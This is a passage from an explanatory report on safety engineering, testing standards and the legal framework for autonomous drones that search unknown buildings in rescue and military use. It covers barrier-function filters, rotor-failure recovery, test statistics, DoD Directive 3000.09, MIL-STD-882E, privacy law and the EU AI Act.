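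Real drones have flown with these filters. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes one that combines all nearby obstacles into a single margin, which keeps the calculation light enough for a small computer. The researchers flew a quadcopter with its own lidar indoors and outdoors, including with a controller set to crash it, and the filter prevented collisions. That test was demanding because a filter has to work even when the software it monitors is badly wrong. The experiments cover only the places where the team flew.

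*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three real flights past nine obstacles without a collision. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position 240 times a second, so the flights do not show how the safety filter would perform if the drone's position estimate drifted.

### When the drone's information is wrong

A barrier function guarantees that the calculated margin stays positive, but if the drone's estimate of its position or surroundings is wrong, the real margin can reach zero while the calculated one is still large. Suppose the drone in the example is 1 m from a glass partition, but its lidar measures the distance to the wall behind the glass, 4 m from the drone. The calculated margin is then 3.5 m instead of 0.5 m, so the filter would allow the drone to fly at the glass at 3.5 m/s.

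*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) tested fast quadcopter flight past an obstacle whose exact size the software did not know. The drone collided with the obstacle when it used a plain barrier filter. A filter that also kept a backup manoeuvre available prevented the collision but caused a wide detour. The paper's own method followed the fast plan until it switched once to a recovery controller. This works if the obstacle's true shape lies within the limits the designer assumed, a condition that an undetected pane of glass does not meet because no limits were assumed for it.

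Drift in the position estimate is easier to deal with. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (Misyats, Harms and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that uses only live distance readings, so it needs neither a consistent map nor an accurate position. The filter runs inside PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and corrects the accelerations that the ordinary controller commands. A drone with this filter could keep its distance from the walls around it even if its position estimate were 2 m off, but the filter would not stop it from hitting obstacles that its sensors miss.

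*Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter can fail together with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera or map. Giving the monitor its own sensor, such as an ultrasonic rangefinder to detect glass, would help.

A monitor also enforces only the limits written into it. A monitor that keeps a drone from hitting walls may still let it search the same corridor twice or mark an occupied room as clear. A designer could add a rule against flying over people, but the software would first have to detect them, and current detectors are poor at detecting people lying on the floor.

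### Learned safety layers

Some safeguards themselves use neural networks. Kulkarni and colleagues added one to protect against drift. It takes raw images from a depth camera with a 4 m range, the direction to the goal and part of the drone's estimated state, and sends the flight controller a speed and direction. They trained it in simulated rooms full of floating objects, adding more clutter as it improved. They then ran it on the real drone, but their paper shows how it steered around obstacles without giving the number of flights or a success rate.

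*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a network that learns the safety margin and a barrier filter that uses it. A tiny Crazyflie quadcopter with this filter completed a task among five moving obstacles without a collision. In a successful run with a ground delivery robot avoiding pedestrians, the learned margin briefly fell below zero, and a buffer the designers had added around the robot prevented contact. Designers should therefore leave extra physical space around people even when the software is supposed to guarantee a distance.

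A learned layer can handle more complicated surroundings than a simple rule. But nobody can fully predict what the network will do in a room unlike those it was trained in, which is the problem the monitor was meant to solve. It seems safer to add such a layer on top of a simple stopping rule than to rely on it alone.

### Flying on after a rotor fails

Braking and hovering are useless as a backup if the drone has lost a rotor, since an ordinary quadcopter then tumbles and falls. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes how a quadcopter kept navigating with only three working propellers.

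The software first has to detect the failure. It compares each motor's actual speed with the commanded speed and treats the motor as failed if it drops to a fifth of that speed or less. A motor that loses its propeller keeps turning, so the software detects a lost propeller by comparing the lift the motors should be producing with how the drone actually moves. In simulation, with the drone following a course at 2 m/s, detection took 28 milliseconds for a stopped motor and 184 milliseconds for a lost propeller.

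The controller then gives up control of the drone's heading, because the three remaining rotors cannot balance the twisting force. The two rotors next to the failed one speed up to carry the weight, and the one opposite almost stops. The drone spins nearly twice a second but can still control its height and direction of travel. Four small plates on the landing gear slow the spin, and a lidar that scans in every direction keeps the map usable. The path planner also lowers its acceleration limit, on the cautious assumption that only two rotors still provide lift.

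In simulated flights at 2 m/s, with 20 flights in each group, the drone recovered from 90% of propeller losses and all motor failures, compared with 60% and 70% for an earlier method. The researchers also tested the real 1.15-kilogram drone by hitting a propeller with a wooden stick while the drone hovered. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds, and the drone dropped from 1 m to 45 cm before climbing back. A drone hovering less than about half a metre above a casualty could therefore hit them before it recovered.

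Besides the indoor course with moving obstacles, the drone flew through a cluttered room in low light and a forest with gaps less than a metre wide, all with a propeller missing. However, the tests of sudden failure took place in hover or on a set course, not between obstacles. The method does not cover the loss of two rotors, and strong wind can worsen control.

Most commercial indoor drones would need hardware and software changes to do this. It would still be a valuable safeguard, because a controlled landing away from people is much safer than a fall. Continuing the search would make less sense, because the operator would get spinning video from a drone that might not survive another failure.

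### Standard test methods

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses buckets to test small drones. Each bucket has a ring or small marks at the bottom, which the drone's camera can see properly only from the right position and angle. NIST's *Pocket Guide for Aerial Drones* (2023) describes tests in which the drone visits ten positions with two buckets at each. At each position, the pilot earns five points for a full view of the ring in one bucket and up to five more for reading the marks in the other, so the maximum score is 100.

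The tests come in open, obstructed and confined versions. The confined version takes place in the dark, without satellite positioning, and 1 m from obstacles (NIST, 2022). Its five tests include landing near a wall and flying around a post. NIST has also developed a small labyrinth for room-to-room searches. It fits inside a 6 m shipping container and has entrances and internal openings 1 m square (NIST, 2024).

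NIST has placed the same buckets in more realistic scenes, including a partly collapsed car park with crushed vehicles and a dark tunnel with an overturned underground train. In the tunnel, the pilots set up their station on the tracks near the train to reduce radio problems and flight times. This was sensible for training, but it avoided one of the main difficulties of a real mission.

The NIST tests are cheap and easy to repeat, so two teams can compare drones fairly. But NIST wrote them for remote pilots, and the score reflects the pilot's skill as well as the drone's performance. The pilot also knows where to go, whereas an autonomous drone has to decide which rooms to search, so a high score shows that a drone flies precisely and has a good camera but doesn't show that it can search a building well.

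The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) adapts some of NIST's methods for indoor and underground drones and adds tests of autonomy. In the obstacle test, a drone starts at least 1.5 m from a wall, fence, plastic mesh or door and flies at it five times from each of several angles. Testers record how many times the drone collides, how close it comes and whether it detected the obstacle, so they can tell whether it failed to detect a mesh or braked too late.

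Norton and colleagues tested eight drones for the US Army but published no results for the obstacle test, which could have provided the missing figures on commercial drones. They left it out because several drones could not avoid obstacles reliably indoors and a failed test could have broken them. They deliberately crashed three drones that had protective guards. The caged Elios 2 kept working after all 90 of its collisions. The Dronut and the Vesper each hit a wall head-on five times. The Dronut could not resume flying after any of its collisions, and the Vesper suffered structural damage every time.

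The doorway test in the handbook allows a drone to touch the frame as long as it does not crash in a way that needs human help. That is reasonable for an empty doorway, but a drone that passes could still brush against a person standing there. The handbook also lets the operator either walk along with the drone or stay at the starting point, as they would in a real mission. A buyer should ask which option the manufacturer used.

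### Simulation and competitions

Simulation lets engineers run thousands of flights, including ones that would destroy a real drone or endanger people. It is good at finding faults, because a drone that hits a simulated cable will probably have trouble with a real one. Success in simulation is weaker evidence that a drone will work in a real building. The Czech-led team, for example, did much worse in the real Subterranean Challenge than in the simulated one.

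*From Human Teams to Autonomous Swarms* (2026) concludes that an autonomous swarm found targets faster than rescue teams on foot or with ordinary drones. However, the swarm flew only in simulation, while the teams searched a real outdoor site. The result is a reason to build and test such a swarm, but it does not show that the swarm would find targets faster than the teams at the same site.

Competitions test real drones in places their developers do not control. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* explains that each scored run of the Subterranean Challenge took place on a course the team had never visited. This is close to flying in an unknown building, and a far better test than flying a laboratory course where the developers have spent months.

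SAPIENCE, a €1.2 million NATO-funded programme, applied this idea to search and rescue. Quadir (2026) describes three rounds in which the same four university teams competed, from London, Delft, Klagenfurt and Huntsville, Alabama. The first round was indoors in 2024, the second was outdoors in 2025, and the third combined both settings in July 2026. City St George's, University of London won the first and third rounds, and the University of Klagenfurt won the second.

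The first round of the NATO-backed competition took place in a London basement, where each team used up to two drones and had only five hours to practise. The drones had to map the space, find mannequins and deliver aid. McCann reports crashes, overheating parts and malfunctions in *The NATO-backed competition advancing understanding of search and rescue drones*. The winning team's camera-based mapping failed in corridors with few visual features, so the students switched to lidar. They had trained their guidance software in simulation, and found that the real drone's momentum affected how it moved around obstacles. A base station assigned each drone's route, which would be a vulnerable arrangement behind concrete.

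*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025), a paper on that round, reports that a neural network could guide a drone through the arena in real time, though less smoothly than on a preplanned route. In the outdoor round, when its camera-based position estimate failed, the University of Klagenfurt team's drone flew on without human help by switching to GPS, which would not have been available inside a building.

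For the final in the Netherlands, large tents stood in for collapsed buildings. According to SAPIENCE's *Competition 3*, the drones had to find eight mannequins, and a team lost 90% of its score if it used satellite positioning. Standing mannequins needed basic supplies, while those lying down needed urgent medical aid, which two drones had to deliver by landing within 2 m of the mannequin at the same time. This tested cooperation well, but a real casualty, unlike a mannequin, might panic or reach for the propellers. Tents also lack the concrete, glass doors and stairwells that cause many of the problems indoors.

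NATO (2026) says the drones had to avoid obstacles and each other without human correction. Neither NATO nor Quadir reports how many collisions occurred, how many mannequins were found or how often a safety pilot stepped in. Without those figures, a fire service cannot use the competition to judge the safety of the teams' drones, although competing may have improved them considerably.

### How many flights are enough

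A run of successful flights gives an upper limit on how often the drone fails, not proof that it never will. If the true failure rate is *p* and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. For large *n*, it is close to:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

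Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

| Flights without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 90 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By this measure, the 90 collisions that the Elios 2 survived are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3% in similar collisions. The handbook accepts a lower confidence level of 80%, at which ten passes through a doorway without a failure show a success rate of at least 85%. That may be enough to choose between two drones, but it is weak evidence that one is safe to fly over an injured person.

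With one failure in 300 flights, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.6%, and testers would need around 475 flights with only that failure to bring the limit back down to 1%. At ten minutes a flight, 300 flights take 50 hours, which is feasible for a manufacturer. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 500 hours of flying without a failure.

The rule also covers only buildings like those in the test. If testers fly 30 times in each of ten similar offices, they have 300 flights but only ten buildings. A drone may avoid a particular glass partition on every flight, or hit it on every flight. If failures depend mainly on the building, the table's line for ten applies, and the drone could still fail in up to 26% of buildings. Flying ten times in each of thirty buildings would take the same flying time and give much better evidence.

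A software update can also make old results unreliable. Norton and colleagues caution that their results describe each drone at the time of testing and that updates may change its performance. A manufacturer that changes the planner after 300 failure-free flights cannot simply add later flights to that total. It can rerun the old tests in simulation and repeat some real flights, but it has to justify how much of the earlier evidence still counts.

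### A safety case for an unknown building

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A factory robot's safety case can be based on the actual factory, but one for a drone entering an unknown building has to cover a range of buildings and what happens if the real one falls outside that range.

Such a case would start by setting the conditions in which the drone may fly, for example no heavy smoke, doorways at least 90 cm wide and limited glass. Either an operator has to be able to check these conditions from outside, or the drone has to detect when they no longer hold. The case would then list the ways people could be hurt, as the US military's system-safety standard also requires, and give the safeguard against each.

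The hardest step is to show that the drone can detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for. Ward and colleagues' monitor does this by comparing the map around the drone with maps from training. But if a glass partition is missing from the map, the map looks like that of an ordinary open room, and the monitor does not trigger a switch. Smoke is easier to detect because it visibly degrades the sensor readings.

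The safety case would also have to show that the backup works when the sensors fail. A drone that has lost its position estimate cannot hover reliably. A slow landing needs less information, but the drone could land on someone. The designer would have to show that the drone can choose between hovering and landing, or that neither is likely to cause serious injury.

It may be easier to show that collisions do little harm than that they almost never happen. A light, fully caged drone flying at 1 m/s can bump into a wall or a standing adult without much risk. Strong evidence is then needed only for the remaining dangers, such as falls, battery fires and false reports. Suppose a drone falls on 1% of flights and someone is underneath in 5% of those cases. It would hit a person about once in 2,000 flights, and the safety case would need evidence that such a hit is rarely serious, even for someone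 who is already injured.

The case for using a drone must address usefulness as well as safety, by showing that the drone finds people or hazards often enough to justify the risk. A monitor that is too cautious can keep the drone out of the rooms it was sent to search.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a complete safety case for an autonomous drone in unknown buildings. The papers on barrier filters, rotor failure and indoor navigation each support one part of such a case, usually with a few flights in a few places. Manufacturers and armies may have fuller cases that they keep confidential. A fire service considering such a drone can ask the manufacturer for its safety case and, in particular, for the number of different buildings the tests covered.

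## Which rules apply inside a building

No aviation authority will ask for a safety case if the drone stays indoors. The FAA says its small-drone rules, Part 107, do not apply indoors because they cover outdoor flight in the national airspace. COLLARIS2 reports the same of the Swedish and Austrian rescue trials. Other laws still apply indoors, but lawmakers wrote them with weapons, employees, recordings or police searches in mind.

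### Where aviation law stops

Aviation law mainly protects shared airspace, and a drone inside a building cannot collide with crewed aircraft. *Not All UAS Operations Will Be Regulated by the FAA* (2014), an analysis from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the FAA's powers cover "navigable" airspace, which does not include the inside of a building. This is only partly convincing as safety policy, because the FAA also has to protect people on the ground, and someone lying under a drone in a corridor is at least as exposed as someone in the street.

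Several useful duties under Part 107 do not apply indoors. Outdoors, a pilot must pass a knowledge test, normally keep the drone in sight, and obey the limits on flight over people. The pilot must also report a crash to the FAA within ten days if it seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to other people's property. Pilots do not have to report the same crash to the FAA if it happens indoors, which helps explain why nobody knows how often indoor drones crash.

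The line between indoors and outdoors is hard to draw in a damaged building. The law firm Wiley Rein gives the example of a stadium with a movable roof, where the FAA will probably regulate a drone flown inside while the roof is open, but the same flight is indoors once the roof closes. A collapsed block of flats may have half a roof, and there seems to be no public FAA ruling on such a case. The firm also expects the FAA to treat the space between skyscrapers as navigable wherever a drone there could harm people or property. By that reasoning, a burned-out hall without a roof counts as outdoors, so a team would be wise to follow the outdoor rules there.

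Open windows cause a more common problem. Aviation rules apply to a drone that takes off in the street until it enters the building through a window. If it then flies autonomously out of a window on the far side, the rules apply again, and the operator can no longer see it. This could happen by accident, because exploration software steers the drone towards unexplored space, including the space outside an open window. An operator can prevent it by ending the search area inside the outer walls. If the drone's position estimate can be off by a metre, the boundary should be more than a metre from the windows, so the drone might not search the floor beneath them.

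### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show what state the system is in, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. A weapon must finish its task within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input.

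Nearly all of this would be useful for an indoor reconnaissance drone. A rule on time and area, for instance, would limit how far a drone could go after losing its link. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous". Although this exclusion mentions only platforms operated remotely or by people on board, a separate one covers all autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. An unarmed drone that flies itself is therefore excluded even if nobody is considered to operate it.

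The directive excludes unarmed drones because its purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or things that commanders did not mean to attack. An unarmed drone cannot use force in this sense, but it can still fall on a casualty or report a phone as a gun. The directive has no requirements for either.

Even for weapons, the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than constant control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not steer it or approve each shot. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claimed instead that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text contains no such requirement and sets out how senior officials can approve weapons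 that select and attack targets by themselves. Extending the directive to unarmed drones would therefore not guarantee that an operator could always call one back.

### A scout that carries a charge or reports a target

The exclusion no longer applies once someone arms the drone. This is realistic because the US Army is already experimenting with drones for breaching, and suppliers such as XTEND sell both indoor drones and strike systems. The table applies the 2023 text to a reconnaissance drone, or scout, in five situations.

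| What the scout does | Who selects the target | Position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Maps rooms and marks people for soldiers to see | Soldiers, if they decide to shoot | Unarmed, so excluded |
| Carries a charge to a door | The operator | Semi-autonomous weapon, with testing and control requirements |
| Carries a charge and chooses the door | The drone | Autonomous weapon, which also needs senior approval |
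| Sends positions to an armed drone that waits for approval | The operator | The armed drone is covered, but the scout's position is unclear |
| Sends positions to an armed drone that attacks without approval | Software | The pair acts as an autonomous weapon, but the scout's own position is unclear |

The directive also covers non-lethal force, so a drone that drops a stun grenade or tear gas into a room is a weapon too. If the drone selects its own targets, three senior officials normally have to approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must now tell Congress about each waiver.

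Arming a scout also makes much of its earlier testing less relevant. Three hundred safe flights through empty houses give some evidence of whether it hits walls, but none of whether it can tell the right door from the one next to it.

A scout drone that sends positions to a weapon is harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that finds potential targets and points them out to operators. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs to work. On that basis, the scout could be part of a weapon system if an armed drone cannot find anyone without the scout's map. The same scout would seem to be only a sensor, like a camera, if it sent that map to a soldier with a rifle.

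Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers each tank. Inside a building, an approval could go out of date in seconds, for example if a soldier approves an attack on a man in a back bedroom just before the man leaves and a child walks in.

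CSIS wants the Pentagon to count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without a person. A reconnaissance drone that only reports what it sees would not meet that definition. But CSIS also argues in the same paper that the directive should cover any military AI agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", and a drone's report can lead to one. The Pentagon would have to choose between these versions, because the wider one would cover nearly every reconnaissance drone.

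A proposal in the House of Representatives calls for new or revised policy on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. This would probably cover a scout drone that labels people as armed, but not one that only draws a floor plan. That boundary seems sensible, because a wrong "armed" label can get someone shot even if the drone carries no weapon.

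### The overdue revision

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. In early December, three months after the deadline, no revised version appeared to be public. The latest published text therefore still excludes unarmed drones, but the Pentagon may have changed this without releasing the new version. By law, it must notify the congressional defence committees of a change within 30 days.

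Outsiders also know little about how the Pentagon decides borderline cases. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has put through the directive's review. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the planned policy update would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff to analyse civilian harm. He had not received an answer when NOTUS interviewed him the following week.

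*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the memo's timetable for a new headquarters that will bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and start operations by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists do not include the directive. Since the command's mission covers unmanned systems in general, it could also set common requirements for unarmed scouts.

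NSPM-11 covers all AI adopted for national security, not only weapons. It requires these systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. An autonomous drone behind concrete does not fit that definition well, because its operator cannot monitor or correct it until it comes back into range. The Pentagon could argue that preflight limits and an onboard runtime monitor are enough, but the memorandum does not settle the point.

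The memorandum gives an injured person no right to sue, but it could affect manufacturers. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles to become contract terms. One of them would prevent suppliers from disabling or substantially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Under such a term, a manufacturer that discovered its drones were flying into glass could warn the army, but could not ground them remotely without the government's approval.

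Congress may put some of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee draft that would require a way for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control, and a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft largely follows Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill whose stated purposes include reviewing military "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. That wording could include unarmed drones, but whether the incident record covers them depends on the final definitions.

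### The military's system-safety standard

The most useful safety rules for an unarmed military drone are in MIL-STD-882E, a Defense Department standard from 2012. Directive 3000.09 applies the standard to weapons, but it also covers unarmed defence systems. Engineers list each hazard, estimate how severe and how likely a mishap would be, and look up the risk in a matrix. The percentages below are the standard's example values for the chance of a mishap over the life of one item.

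| Chance | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable, 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional, 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote, 0.0001% to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable, below 0.0001% | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic mishap kills or permanently and totally disables someone. A critical one causes a permanent partial disability, such as the loss of an eye, or puts at least three people in hospital. A marginal one causes someone to miss at least a day's work, and anything less is negligible. Each category also has a financial threshold, starting at $10 million for a catastrophic loss. Under these thresholds, the loss of a small drone alone is negligible.

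If a drone hits someone once in 2,000 flights and lasts for 100 flights, the chance that it hits someone during its life is about 5%. If a typical hit makes the person miss a day's work, the matrix classes the likelihood as probable and the severity as marginal, and rates the risk as serious. If one hit in 1,000 is fatal, the lifetime chance of a death is about 0.005%. The matrix classes that likelihood as remote and the severity as catastrophic, and also rates the risk as serious. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, only an official above the programme manager can accept a serious risk.

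The matrix's "remote" row covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so a propeller guard that cut the chance of a death from 0.005% to 0.0005% would leave the rating at serious. The rating also depends on whether engineers use the chance of a hit per flight or over the drone's life. If they used the chance per flight, a hit that makes someone miss a day of work would drop from serious to medium, although the drone would be no safer. A buyer who sees only the final rating should ask how many flights it is based on.

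The standard also grades software by how much control it has. The highest grade covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when nothing else can detect a fault and intervene in time. An autonomous drone that has lost its link may fit this description, though an independent runtime monitor could justify a lower grade. If a fault in software at the highest grade could kill or permanently disable someone, engineers have to analyse the software's requirements, design and code, and run thorough safety tests. Reading the code reveals little about how a neural network will behave in an unfamiliar room, so most of the evidence for learned software has to come from the tests.

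MIL-STD-882E binds a manufacturer mainly through its contract. Contracts for large development programmes normally require the standard, but a unit that buys a few commercial drones may not. The standard is also better suited to falls and battery fires than to false reports. If soldiers shoot an unarmed man because the drone labelled him as armed, an analysis limited to the aircraft would miss the hazard, because the drone did not crash or touch anyone. Engineers can cover this hazard by treating the drone's report as a safety-critical output.

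The armed services also have airworthiness rules, since military aircraft do not need ordinary civil certification. An assessment establishes whether an aircraft can fly safely within stated limits, and it may be fairly simple for a small, cheap drone. Approval for outdoor use is little evidence that a drone can fly safely in a dark stairwell, unless the stated limits include one.

### The duty to verify a target

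In an armed conflict, the law of war governs what soldiers do with a drone's report. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. When in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian, and they must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

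These duties fall on people, so they apply whether or not the drone is armed. In a block of flats where few people have guns, most reports of an armed person would be false, so a soldier who fires based only on such a report has verified very little. A drone that stays in the room can look again from another angle, which makes a better check feasible. Even if the drone is behind concrete, a team that is not under fire may be able to wait for a picture.

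Soldiers also may not attack someone whom they recognise, or should recognise, as surrendering. Most detection software is designed to detect people and objects, not signs of surrender such as raised hands or a white cloth. In Shejaiya, soldiers misread a written plea for help that a drone had filmed, and they could not have read it at all if the drone had sent only labels instead of video.

The protocol also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, not just during attacks, which is broad enough to include reconnaissance. This duty would be a reason to fit propeller guards or keep a drone from hovering over a sleeping family, but it is too general for an engineer to use in deciding how much space to leave between a drone and people.

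### Employees, occupants and recordings

Civil rescue services have duties to their own staff. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. These could include a drone returning through a corridor full of firefighters. The federal law does not cover city and state employees, including many firefighters. They have this protection only in the roughly half of states that run their own approved programme. The law also exempts military personnel and uniquely military operations.

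A 1989 European directive requires employers to assess the risks to their workers. Armed forces, police and civil protection services may depart from it where their work unavoidably conflicts with it, but they must still protect their own people as far as possible.

None of these laws is mainly about the person trapped in the building. British law gives that person more protection, because the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to protect people they do not employ, so far as is reasonably practicable. A British fire service that introduced an indoor drone would therefore have to consider the casualty as well as the crew. This duty is probably the closest thing to an existing safety law for occupants, although it includes no test for drones.

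In Europe, data protection law also applies to drones indoors. COLLARIS2 warns that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a drone records people. Rescuers do not need consent from someone who is unconscious, because the GDPR allows them to process personal data to protect a life. They must still collect only the data they need and keep it only as long as necessary.

An autonomous drone makes this harder because it records every room to navigate. After a search, its memory may hold an accurate map of a family's home, video of their bedrooms and pictures of an injured child. The team could keep the part that shows the casualty and delete the rest, unless investigators need it. A drone that stored only a map and its detections would protect privacy better, but nobody could check afterwards why it had marked a room as clear.

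The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. NSPM-11 bans the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" in national security work, but whether surveillance is unlawful depends on other laws.

### Searching a home

For American police, the most important of those laws is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police had searched a house when they pointed a thermal imager at it from the street. Flying a drone with such a camera into the house is much more intrusive, so police will normally need a warrant, consent or an emergency.

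The emergency exception to the warrant requirement covers many of the flights in this report. The Supreme Court has allowed officers to enter a home without a warrant when they reasonably believe that someone inside is seriously hurt or in immediate danger. It has also allowed firefighters to enter a burning building without a warrant and to stay for a reasonable time afterwards to find the cause. If they come back days later, they generally need a warrant or consent.

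A search without a warrant must not go beyond what the emergency justifies, and an autonomous drone could exceed that limit. If it enters a house to find one injured man and finds him in the first bedroom, a program that looks for unexplored space will still send it into the study, where it will film the papers on the desk. With no reason to think anyone else is hurt, a court could rule that the rest of the flight was an unlawful search. The operator can avoid this by setting the drone to stop once it finds him, but it might then miss a second casualty nobody knew about, and the operator cannot change the setting if the link has failed.

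For the same reason, sending a drone into a building is already a search, and police should not treat it as a harmless first step. The need to check for an emergency does not prove that there is one. The Fourth Amendment does not generally protect people in foreign homes who have no substantial connection to the United States, so a military search there depends mainly on the law of war and local law.

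### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An indoor drone built only for an army is therefore outside the Act. If the manufacturer also sells the drone to fire brigades, the exemption no longer covers the product as a whole. An army drone used to help after an earthquake can also come under the Act for that use. Soldiers and rescuers often use the same equipment, so many manufacturers will have to plan for the Act.

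It is less clear which duties would then apply. The Act is strictest on "high-risk" systems, which must have risk management, suitable training data, activity records and effective human oversight, including a way to stop the system safely. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that decides where to send emergency services or which patients need care first. Software that only finds people in a burning flat is not obviously on the list, but it might be if it also ranked casualties by how urgently they needed a doctor.

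Software that keeps the drone from crashing could also count as high-risk, because the Act covers safety components in certain regulated products. For drones covered by EU aviation law, however, EU lawmakers have to take most of the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules, and the Act does not impose those requirements directly. The resulting rules could improve a drone sold for both indoor and outdoor use, but the aviation rules for operating it would still not apply indoors.

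The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A fire service buying a drone in 2026 could still ask for the same risk analysis and activity records in its contract.

### Whether indoor drones need their own rules

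Wiley Rein's analysis makes a case for managing indoor drones without new regulation. People who are hurt can sue for negligence, and an organisation that wants insurance has to show its insurer that it has dealt with the risks. The firm proposed a voluntary safety code for designing, operating and maintaining indoor drones and for training their operators. It was thinking of shopping malls, where a security manager can study the building and plan routes in advance.

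A voluntary code is also useful because it is easy to change. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on military AI can be out of date six months after its adoption. A legal requirement for a particular sensor could become outdated just as quickly, and requiring a licence for each flight would make no sense when a building is on fire. Even a drone that crashes often may be safer than sending in a firefighter.

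But insurers and courts can do little about accidents they never hear about. Insurers set their conditions partly from past claims, and no rule like the FAA's requires indoor crashes to be reported. Many rescue services are also too small to test a drone in thirty buildings themselves, so they have to rely on the manufacturer. No law discussed here requires manufacturers to show how well a drone finds people on the floor, detects glass or behaves after losing its link.

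A narrow set of indoor rules would address this better than a full licensing system. Teams could report every injury and serious loss of control, with reports from secret military missions going to an internal military record. Manufacturers could publish results from a common indoor test that included glass, a lost link and people lying down. Neither rule would delay a rescue, because teams would report after the flight and manufacturers would test before the sale. NIST's drone tests and the methods developed for the US Army could be a starting point, though they would need more tests of what an autonomous drone does without its operator.

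## Who answers for a crash

Suppose an autonomous drone loses its radio link while searching a burned block of flats. Its makers programmed it to land when this happens, and it comes down on a man trapped under a fallen ceiling. The blades damage one of his eyes. He will want to know what happened and who will pay for his treatment, and the fire service will want to know whether it can fly the drone again tomorrow. The answers depend on who has to report the injury, what the drone recorded, and which laws protect the people who built, bought and flew it.

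### Who has to report it

The FAA's crash-reporting rule does not apply indoors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American civil aviation accidents, counts a drone flight that kills or seriously injures someone as an accident, but it is unclear whether it would investigate one inside a flat. Outdoors, it does investigate injuries to a single person. AVweb's *NTSB Investigating Drone Pilot Injury* describes a drone in Georgia that would not land next to a county jail because its software restricts flight near high-security sites. The pilot suffered severe nerve and tendon damage while trying to pull out the battery as the drone hovered.

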